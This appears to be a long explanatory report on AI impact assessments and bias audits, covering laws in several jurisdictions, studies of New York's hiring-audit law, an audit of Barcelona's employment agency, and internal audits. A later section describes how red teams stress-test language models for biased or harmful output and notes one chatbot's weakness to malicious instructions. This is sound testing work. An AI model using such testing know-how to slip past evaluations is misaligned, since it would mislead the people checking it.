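Business groups, including the Colorado Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Technology Association, campaigned to delay or rewrite the 2024 act. They argued that its definitions were vague, that compliance would be expensive, especially for small companies, and that developers would take their business to other states. Governor Polis had signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. In December 2025, a federal executive order against state AI laws singled out Colorado for criticism.

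Privacy advocates put more weight on checks made before a decision. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, has long argued for compulsory assessments and testing, because the people a system affects usually can't see how it works. By that standard, Colorado's new law puts the burden on the wrong person, because the rejected applicant has to start the inquiry even though the company has the data.

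The assessment itself probably costs little. The Dutch meetings take 20 to 35 hours of staff time in total, plus a lawyer's research, and Canada's form can take far less time. Testing costs more, as does getting documents from a reluctant developer. A company may also worry that a plaintiff's lawyer could later find a risk it had written down, and simplifying the form will not remove that concern.

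Larger cost estimates usually cover several duties. A 2024 analysis for California's privacy regulator put the first-year cost of the regulator's draft rules at about $3.5 billion, but those rules also covered cybersecurity audits and consumer notices. The regulator narrowed the rules before adopting them.

Colorado's replacement law also costs companies money. An assessment costs roughly the same whether a company rejects 100 people or 10,000, while the cost of explanations and human reviews grows with the number of rejections. Software can write the explanations cheaply, but it can't do the human reviews. The new law could well cost a large employer more than the old one. Small companies are more likely to save money, though the 2024 act had already exempted many of them.

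Europe has had the same dispute, and the delay hasn't settled it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real". She is right that postponing a duty doesn't make it less burdensome. But Article 27 requires only six descriptions and a notification, so it probably couldn't be made much lighter without removing the duty altogether.

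### Rules for governments: Canada and the US

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, with some exceptions such as national security systems. Departments had until June 2026 to bring older systems into line with the 2025 amendments, so the same rules now apply to old and new systems.

The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, and Parliament never voted on it. A department that ignores it faces internal consequences, such as orders to fix the problem, but no outside regulator can fine the department. The directive doesn't cover private companies. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a proposed law that would have regulated them, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

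The US federal government has a comparable instruction, Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and the results of a review by someone who didn't build the system. An official must also accept the remaining risk in writing.

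Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Agencies publish lists of their AI systems, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish the assessments. The budget office can withdraw or rewrite the memorandum without Congress, as it did with the previous administration's version, and members of the public can't sue to enforce it.

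### Rules for companies: California and South Korea

California's rules are part of its privacy law and took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million. A business must write a risk assessment before it uses software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions about jobs, credit, housing, education or health care. Selling personal data or using it to train certain kinds of AI also requires an assessment. The supermarket would probably have to assess its screener, because no recruiter reads the CVs of low-scoring applicants.

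The business must describe the purpose, the data, the benefits, the harms to people's privacy and the safeguards, and record whether it will go ahead. The rules list discrimination as one of the harms it may consider. Their stated goal is for businesses to restrict or abandon a use whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but each business makes that judgment itself.

A business has until 31 December 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026 and are still going on. By April 2028 it must start reporting to the California Privacy Protection Agency how many assessments it has done, with a signed statement from an executive. The agency sees the full assessments only if it asks for them, and the business then has 30 days to produce them.

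South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its list of "high-impact" uses includes hiring, loan screening and decisions on public services. Companies that develop such AI or offer services based on it must have a risk management plan, human oversight and records of their safety measures. Under Article 35, they must also "endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. This only requires them to try, so a company that makes a weak attempt and never finishes the assessment may not have broken the law. Government bodies are supposed to favour products that have been assessed, which gives companies selling to the state a commercial reason to do an assessment.

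The science ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them. A company that defies such an order can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), although the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

### Who can read the assessment, and who can stop the system?

| Rule | Who sees the assessment | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
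| EU, Article 27 (from December 2027) | The regulator; the public gets a summary from most public authorities | The national regulator |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Nobody, as the law requires none | The attorney general, by suing over a violation |
| Canada, federal directive | Everyone | The officials who must approve the system |
| US, M-25-21 | The agency | The agency itself |
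| California, privacy rules | The business, and the regulator on request | The regulator, by ordering an end to a violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The business | The ministry, by ordering an end to a violation |

Only Canada publishes full assessments as a rule, and there the government is assessing itself. The companies in the table can keep theirs private, so it is almost impossible for outsiders to criticize a bank's or an employer's assessment unless a regulator or a court obtains it.

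The regulators' powers in the last column also have different triggers. In California and South Korea, the regulator acts when a company breaks a rule, and a company whose honest, thorough assessment produces alarming findings may not have broken one. European regulators can go further. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* text, a regulator must investigate if it has reason to think that a system endangers people's rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the regulator can demand that the company correct it within at most 15 working days or withdraw it, and can ban or restrict the system if the company doesn't act. According to Springlex's unofficial copy of Article 82, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), the regulator must also require action when a high-risk system follows every rule but still endangers people's rights.

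But a regulator has to suspect a problem before it can use these powers. It would receive the hospital's assessment, which might raise a suspicion. The supermarket wouldn't have to send one, so the regulator would probably depend on a complaint from an applicant who had seen only her own rejection.

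## Do assessments and bias audits find real problems?

An organisation can skip an assessment, carry out one that misses the faults, or find the faults and change nothing. There is less evidence about each of these failures than about the one before, because each is harder to study. Researchers can check whether organisations publish assessments by searching for them. To learn whether an assessment caught the faults, they need data on how the system treats people, which they usually have to get from the organisation itself. To learn whether the assessment changed anything, they also need some idea of what would have happened without it.

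### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of whether employers do the checks, because they have to publish the results. The city enacted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must have an independent auditor audit the tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

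The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although it might face a case under ordinary discrimination law. The hope was that applicants would avoid the worst employers and that publicity would push companies towards fairer tools, but neither can happen if employers don't publish.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

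The researchers found no audit for 95% of the employers, but they could not show that any of these employers broke the law. Some may not use an automated hiring tool. Others may have sent their notices by email, posted the audit somewhere obscure, or still been looking for an auditor. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two supermarket chains bought the same hiring screener, one of them would not need an audit if its recruiters gave equal weight to the score and the cover letter. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

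An employer could also commission an audit, dislike the result and keep it private. A year of maximum fines for a single violation comes to $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students' search found 13 distinct reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. These results are hard to interpret because we would see the same pattern if the tools were fair or if employers published only favorable audits.

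Canada has a milder version of the problem. In November 2025 its government released a register of AI systems in federal institutions. The register has 409 entries, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), whereas departments had published only 22 impact assessments by August 2024. Many of the systems probably don't need an assessment, since 86% are for internal use, but internal tools can still affect the public, as one that sorts visa applications does. The entries describe each system's technical abilities and who developed it, but contain much less about how much discretion staff have, what training they get, or how uncertain the outputs are. Readers would need those facts to work out which systems shape decisions about people.

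### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025, and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had made test calls to the city's 311 phone line to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

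The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It had received very few complaints, but that proves little because most test complaints were misdirected. Applicants also can't complain about a tool they don't know the employer uses.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these, so some may turn out to be harmless. But the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which makes it more likely that it missed problems. The 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union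 and had all posted something, so the review did not cover employers that posted nothing.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined, citing limited resources, to look for violations that nobody had complained about or to study why so few people complain. Wright and colleagues had written that the law didn't let the department investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it did.

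DLA Piper, which advises employers, and Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, expect stricter enforcement. They may be right about employers that publish a poor audit. But an employer that publishes nothing still seems to run little risk, which is the wrong incentive for a law that depends on publication.

### What a published audit can miss

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for every audit published under the law. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so anyone who had not saved the earlier results could no longer compare the two.

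Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and leaving them out can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 men and 50 women don't state their sex, and the tool selects 30 of those men and 10 of those women. The published ratio is still 0.90, but the ratio for all 300 applicants is 0.69. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for such missing data in the published audits, they found that the tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8.

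Another weakness is the law's measure for tools that give scores. The auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket chain and 50 of each score above the median, the auditor would report an impact ratio of 1.0. But if the recruiters read only the 20 highest-scoring CVs, and 16 of those are from men, the impact ratio for having a CV read is 0.25.

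Auditors also have a lot of freedom over the data. Some of the audits rely on "test data" rather than the results of real applicants. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law allows an audit to leave out some past data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses the omission. Under the rules, auditors also largely decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An honest auditor needs some of this freedom because hiring tools differ, but an employer can look for an auditor who will use it in the employer's favor.

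### How pooling the results hides bias

An auditor who combines several jobs in one calculation can make bias disappear. In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for each job:

| | Selected from Group A | Selected from Group B | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.8 |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

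Someone from Group B who applied for the first job had half the chance of someone from Group A, even though the pooled figures show perfect equality. The second job favoured Group B, but that doesn't help the person who applied for the first.

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found this happening on a large scale. They obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 employees in the role, and the model recommended applicants who played similarly. The data covered about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

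Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold, and researchers at pymetrics had already reported similar combined results. Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Of the 772 positions with enough data on race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants, 82 (10.62%) showed it.

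These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for them at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications would have been recommended. Asian applicants faced adverse impact at 5.3% of the positions tested, which received 15% of their applications.

The 10.62% figure is conservative. Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, which the researchers expect led them to undercount these positions.

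The results don't establish that any employer broke the law, since an employer can sometimes justify a test with an adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. They also didn't know how each employer used the recommendations. Other kinds of screening software might produce different results.

Even so, the findings are a reason for caution about relying on tests before release. The company aimed to remove bias from every model it built. Outside researchers, in a study the company funded, found that the seven models they inspected had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. Evidently, a developer can take such precautions and still supply models that fail with real applicants, who may differ from the people in the test data.

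New York's guidance may encourage auditors to pool data. In one of its examples, a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers, and the auditor appears to merge it all before calculating the ratios. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

Calculating a separate ratio for each job makes the ratios less reliable, because chance has more effect when fewer people apply. But pooling the jobs can create a gap that no single job has. Suppose one job accepts half of the applicants from each group and another accepts a tenth. If 80 of Group A's 100 applicants choose the easier job and 80 of Group B's 100 choose the harder one, the tool selects 42 people from Group A and 18 from Group B. The pooled ratio is 0.43, although both groups had the same chance at each job. An auditor should therefore report both the pooled and the separate ratios, with the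 number of applicants behind each.

### A full outside audit: Barcelona's employment agency

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined a whole hiring process, whereas a bias audit under the New York law looks at one tool. She works for the auditing organisation Eticas and studied Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. Her data contained about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

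The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst enters search terms in TalentClue, a commercial platform, which searches the database and returns a list of profiles. The analyst then picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews people and decides. Galdón-Clavell worked out how bias could enter at each stage and whether the agency could see it. She also compared the candidates with the city's labour force and calculated shortlisting rates by sex, age, education and country of origin. She broke down the results for men and women by salary and contract type, and tracked them over time.

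Overall, the process looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be chance. The breakdown looked different:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
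| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

The gap was not significant for jobs paying less than €15,000. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries averaging €1,147 a year less than men's, and women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors. An audit that compared only the overall hiring of men and women would have missed all of this.

The most striking result was that the data contained no one aged 55 or over at any stage, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, analysts' searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An auditor who only calculated ratios between the groups in the file would not have noticed that this group was missing.

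But Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the gaps. TalentClue did not tell her or the agency how it matches and ranks candidates. Its software lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used or why they left people off a shortlist. The data did not include qualifications or experience, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's sex. Women may have had less relevant experience for the better-paid jobs, or analysts may have passed over equally good women. The audit gives the agency good reason to investigate, and its recommendations start with better records, which the agency needs to find the cause.

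The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also changed over time, shrinking from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Some of that drop came from the overall rate halving, from about 18% to 9%. But if the two groups were of similar size, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher also rose, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9. An audit in either year alone would have been misleading about the other. Galdón-Clavell argues for continuous monitoring alongside periodic audits. This would also produce findings sooner, since hers came out almost four years after the last application in the data.

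### What written assessments turn up

Written assessments depend much more on what the people completing them can think of. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) report the largest collection, 107 assessments they carried out with the teams that build an audio-streaming company's recommendation and subscription systems. They also interviewed eight people about the process. Recommending songs is very different from hiring, although recommendations do affect what musicians earn.

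The teams came up with problems specific enough for an engineer to investigate, which made them far more useful than a general warning about "bias". One system automatically compiled an artist's work, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. Popular artists could crowd out newer ones. Fraud checks might block genuine customers, and recommendations could be worse in countries where the company had little data.

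Measuring the suspected problems was harder. The form had questions about what tests a team had run for unequal outcomes and the threshold for correcting them. Many teams had no suitable measure, nothing to compare a result with, and no agreed level at which to act. They also lacked time and engineers, and some had inherited old systems that they didn't fully understand. Teams that depended on another team's system often couldn't persuade that team to prioritize fixing it.

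Ashar and colleagues intended the assessments to show where someone should look more closely, not to serve as technical audits. The assessments seem to have done that. But listeners and musicians who might have experienced the harms took no direct part, so the list contains only what employees thought of.

Outside assessors can help with this, even when they have little time. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes 13 "light-touch" assessments that Eticas made with a German development programme between 2022 and 2026. The systems, in Africa and Asia-Pacific, included a landslide warning model in Rwanda and a chatbot that advises farmers in Kenya and India. The developers shared documents, code, training data and models, and went through the risks with Eticas and local experts.

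The assessors found risks worth acting on in all 13 systems. For software that estimates coffee yields in Uganda, they recommended a better balance of men and women in the training data, and removing farmers' identities before any data became public. The team behind the farming chatbot had worked hard to make its answers accurate, but had no structured defence against people manipulating it with malicious instructions. Most of the systems were at an early stage, when such problems take little work to fix.

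Almost any system has room for improvement, so a score of 13 out of 13 is not very impressive. A method that always finds something doesn't help a funder decide which systems to stop. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are also judging their own organisation's work. Still, the recommendations are concrete enough for a developer to test.

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visitor visa applications by risk, which affects how officers handle them. The department has published an impact assessment and an expert review of the system. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit.

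They found three gaps between the official account and applicants' experiences. The official documents present the system as transparent, but applicants could not see how it reached its results, so they formed theories by comparing cases. The documents also describe a uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences varied with their nationality and their country's standing in the world. Finally, officials gave little weight to waiting, which applicants experienced as a serious harm in its own right.

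The study suggests that the assessors overlooked effects that applicants could have described if asked. Under Canada's current scoring, a department can get the full reduction in its risk score without earning any points for consultation. The study does not show that the assessors overlooked an error in the software, because Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants and can't tell which part of the process caused a delay or refusal. Some of their complaints may be about Chinook, the department's separate spreadsheet-based tool that summarises applications for officers, or about the officers themselves.

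### Does anything change afterwards?

Ashar and colleagues report that assessments at the streaming company led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search, to less use of personal data, and to extra safety mechanisms. They acknowledge that an assessment's effects are not always visible. Outsiders can't check the reported changes because the study doesn't name the company or its systems.

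An audit can also find serious faults and then disappear. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas examined a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children, and each month the system suggested alerts for those in the top 5%. The system was supposed to detect violations of children's rights, but according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the auditors found that the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. Its developers had chosen that outcome because it was the easiest to predict. Children the authorities had never noticed could therefore get low scores even if they were being treated very badly.

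The developers' main evidence of quality was a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of ranking, which means the model would rank a child who was later separated above one who was not 94% of the time. But only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, and the model missed roughly a quarter of them. For every 1,000 children, it would raise about 50 alerts and identify two of the three who were later separated, which is probably much worse than a social worker who heard "94%" would expect.

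Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on the recommendations, and assume the system is still running. Eticas seems to have done the technical work well, but outsiders can't hold the government to findings they haven't seen.

Outsiders did see what happened in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council told staff to study whether cameras and image recognition could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city put cameras on a vehicle that drove around one district, and companies used the pictures to train software to recognise objects such as potholes and illegally dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

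The city's privacy office was already working on an impact assessment with researchers from Data & Society, a non-profit research organisation. According to Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* page, their group started in May 2023 to develop assessments that involve the people a system affects. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, report that many residents told them they feared the city would use the software to punish people who lived in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. Residents also wanted to know the software's purpose and whether the city was doing enough about high rents.

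During the assessment, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot. The article raised many of the same concerns, and the public reaction was fierce. The city then dropped the search for tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety.

The newspaper seems to have quickly achieved what the residents' recorded concerns had not. But the assessors had not finished, and the city had planned to consider residents' views before using the software more widely, so it might have narrowed the pilot anyway. The assessment may also have shaped the replacement plan, since road safety had emerged as a priority in the discussions with residents.

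Young and Kneese accept that organisations often respond more readily to political backlash and legal risk than to documented concerns. They still defend assessments for starting conversations that might not otherwise happen and leaving a written record. Contact with residents can also change how city staff think, and Young and Kneese see slowing a project as a benefit because it leaves time to negotiate changes. The argument for delay is persuasive for software that could make someone lose their home, but less so for pothole detection, where delay also has drawbacks.

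Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials and hold more of the process in public, with separate sessions for the people most at risk. City staff told them that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the newspaper's concerns. They also suggest working with journalists and campaigners, but this could make organisations less willing to let assessors in, for fear of embarrassment.

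### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measured whether assessing a system leads to fairer decisions. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar systems with and without an assessment, using data on what happened to the people affected. A before-and-after comparison could also help, as long as nothing else important changed at the same time. New York has neither comparison, and Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't know whether the law is reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor. Amsterdam came closer to a proper test when it assessed a welfare fraud model and then tried the model on real applications.

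The studies also don't show how often assessments miss serious faults. Someone could estimate this by giving outside auditors the data for systems that have already passed an assessment and counting the serious faults they find. The Barcelona audit shows that this kind of audit is possible, though it needs years of records and an organisation willing to hand them over.

From December 2027, Europe's assessment duty will cover public hospitals but not supermarkets, so researchers could check whether the same hiring screener treats applicants more fairly at hospitals. They would have to account for other differences between the employers and get selection rates from both, which neither has to publish.

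## How does an internal team test a system for unfair or harmful behaviour?

The auditor in Barcelona worked from records that were up to nine years old and never learned how the commercial platform ranked candidates. A developer's own staff have much better access. They can examine the training data, question the engineers and try out the system while it is still easy to change. They can use that access to audit a product throughout its development, to red-team it, or to do both.

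### An audit in five stages

Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a widely cited design for an internal audit in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where companies keep records that let an inspector retrace a decision. In their design, a dedicated team of employees audits the product before launch against the company's own published AI principles.

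| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built which part, interview them, and start a list of possible failures | Map of the people involved; interview records; failure analysis |
| Collecting documents | Check that the product team has kept proper records | Checklist; model cards; datasheets |
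| Testing | Try to cause the failures on the list | Test results; risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and plan repairs | Repair plan; design history file; summary report |

The failure analysis is a standard engineering exercise in which a team works through a design and notes how each part could fail and what would follow. The risk chart rates each failure high, mid or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and whom it covers. The product team should write both during development, but auditors sometimes have to write missing ones.

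Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with an invented photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During mapping, the auditors realise it could fail autistic people and people from cultures where they are expected not to smile in formal photographs. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training pictures were 45 or younger, so the testers know to try older faces. At the end, the company might retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

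Raji and colleagues' other hypothetical product is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A missed case could lead to a child's death, and a false alarm could separate a family. They conclude that the company might have to stall or cancel the project.

The company would make that decision at the reflection stage, once it has the test results. A project can also stall earlier, because the audit review can't begin until the required documents exist. The auditors write the repair plan with the engineers, but the company's leaders decide whether to launch, and the auditors can't veto that decision. Raji and colleagues ask how close to equal a model's results for different groups must be, and leave the answer to future standards. A company could therefore complete all five stages, rate a risk as high, and release the product anyway.

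It is also hard to tell how well the process works, because both examples are invented. Others have recommended it. A respondent sent the paper by Raji and colleagues to NIST in August 2021, when the agency was collecting ideas for its risk management framework. Digital Government Hub's *Closing the AI accountability gap* lists it, with its original five stages, as a resource for government. Neither recommendation is evidence that an audit of this kind has stopped a release.

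### How a red team looks for social harms

Red-teaming belongs in the testing stage, but for language models it has become a practice of its own. The team first chooses which harms to test for. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's red team and recommend starting with what could happen to people, then working backwards to possible causes. Suppose the supermarket chain replaces its screener with a language model that reads CVs. The harms could include rejecting more women, leaving foreign qualifications out of summaries, and writing colder letters to some applicants than to others. The team should write down what counts as a failure before it starts, or it will end up debating each answer separately.

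Next, each tester gets a scenario and a person to imitate, usually an ordinary user, such as a recruiter who pastes in a CV and asks for an opinion. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when a well-meaning user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately provokes it. They complain that most safety research overlooks such accidents.

The testers then record the exact prompt, the full answer, and the model's version and settings. Without these records, a colleague can't repeat the test or check whether a later version has improved. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions that every red team should answer, including which version of the model was tested and whether the exercise can be reproduced.

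The team also has to rate how bad each answer is. Microsoft's team uses language models to judge simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, and relies on specialists in fields such as medicine. It can be hard for either to detect unfairness from a single answer. For example, a lukewarm summary of a good CV looks harmless until someone compares it with the warmer summary that the same CV received under another name.

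### One bad answer is not a rate

A tester submits a CV to the chain's language model under the name Claire Murphy, and the model recommends an interview. The tester then changes only the name, to Amina Hussein, and the model recommends rejection.

This result doesn't prove bias, because language models often answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose the CV is borderline and the model recommends an interview 60% of the time under either name. Then 24% of such pairs (0.6 × 0.4) will favour Claire and another 24% will favour Amina, even though the name has no effect. A tester who tries ten pairs has a 94% chance of finding at least one that favours Claire, and could report it as proof of bias.

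Repeating the test helps the team distinguish a real difference from chance. If the model recommends Claire in 30 of 50 tries and Amina in 24 of 50, the impact ratio is 0.80, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 27% of the time. If the counts were 300 and 240 out of 500, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand times. The team would then know a lot about how the model treats this CV under these two names, but very little about how it treats other applicants.

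A better test uses many CVs and several names from each group. Here are invented results for 400 CVs, each of which the team submitted once under a Group A name and once under a Group B name:

| Result for the same CV | Number of CVs |
|---|---|
| Interview under both names | 180 |
| Rejection under both names | 140 |
| Interview only under the Group A name | 50 |
| Interview only under the Group B name | 30 |

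The model recommended 230 of the 400 CVs (57.5%) with Group A names and 210 (52.5%) with Group B names. The name changed the result for 80 CVs, of which 50 were recommended only with a Group A name and 30 only with a Group B name. If names made no difference, those 80 would divide about equally, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen only about 3% of the time. So the names probably do matter. A report that listed only the 50 CVs favoured by a Group A name would exaggerate the effect, which is a gap of five percentage points once the other 30 are counted.

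The impact ratio of 0.91 is well above the 0.8 warning line, but it offers little reassurance. The two groups have identical CVs, so a difference in base rates can't explain a consistent gap between them.

This test also has a major limitation, because the original screener could mark women down without using their names. Changing the name on a CV does not remove a two-year career break, so a model could pass the name test perfectly and still reject more women. Testers can vary the career break too, but then the CVs differ in something an employer might legitimately consider, and someone has to decide whether it should count.

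The easiest repair is to hide the names from the model, which would close this gap but would not address career breaks. Whatever the repair, the team should retest with new CVs (and new names, if the model still sees them), because the engineers may have adjusted the model until it passed the old test. The retest also needs enough pairs. With 400 pairs, the five-point gap has a margin of error of about four points either way, so if the gap after the repair were two points, the team could not tell whether the repair had worked. Measuring a gap to within two points would take about 1,900 pairs. Software can run that many in an afternoon, but writing enough realistic and varied CVs takes longer.

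### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. One of the eight lessons Bullwinkel and colleagues draw from this work is that social harms are common but harder to measure than security holes. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tester may not know how often the same prompt would produce it, why it happened, or which other prompts would do the same.

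To address the uncertainty about frequency, the team sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator. Its testers wrote prompts about people in everyday scenes without mentioning their sex, such as a secretary talking to a boss in a conference room, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong stereotype but not to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 60%. If 45 of the 50 showed a female secretary, for example, the generator's underlying rate would probably lie between about 79% and 96%.

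Bullwinkel and colleagues published four sample pictures without any counts, so readers can copy the method but can't tell how biased the image generator was. A count would also need a standard for comparison. A company might want women to make up half of the pictured secretaries, or the same share as among real secretaries, and that choice would determine whether 45 women in 50 pictures was a fault.

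The team has also tested how chatbots respond to distressed users. Testers played roles such as someone who had lost a relative and held long conversations with the chatbots. The team is developing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. It also tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The developers had done the later stage of training, which includes safety training, only in English, but the models' refusals of harmful requests carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume the same would happen in languages with much less training text, and they note that what counts as harmful also differs between cultures.

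Microsoft's red team only finds problems, and the product teams repair them. The company tested and repaired the Phi-3 models over several rounds. Bullwinkel and colleagues favour this over a single round, partly because a repair can introduce a new fault. They do not report how many findings led to a repair or delayed a launch. The figure of 100 products is therefore good evidence that Microsoft does this work on a large scale, but it does not show how much safer or fairer the products became.

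### Testing without knowing who people are

Invented applicants are useful partly because personal data about real ones is hard to get. To compare a system's results by race or disability, a team has to know each person's race or disability, but many organisations never ask and many people decline to answer. As a result, a developer can have complete access to its model and still not know how it treats disabled applicants.

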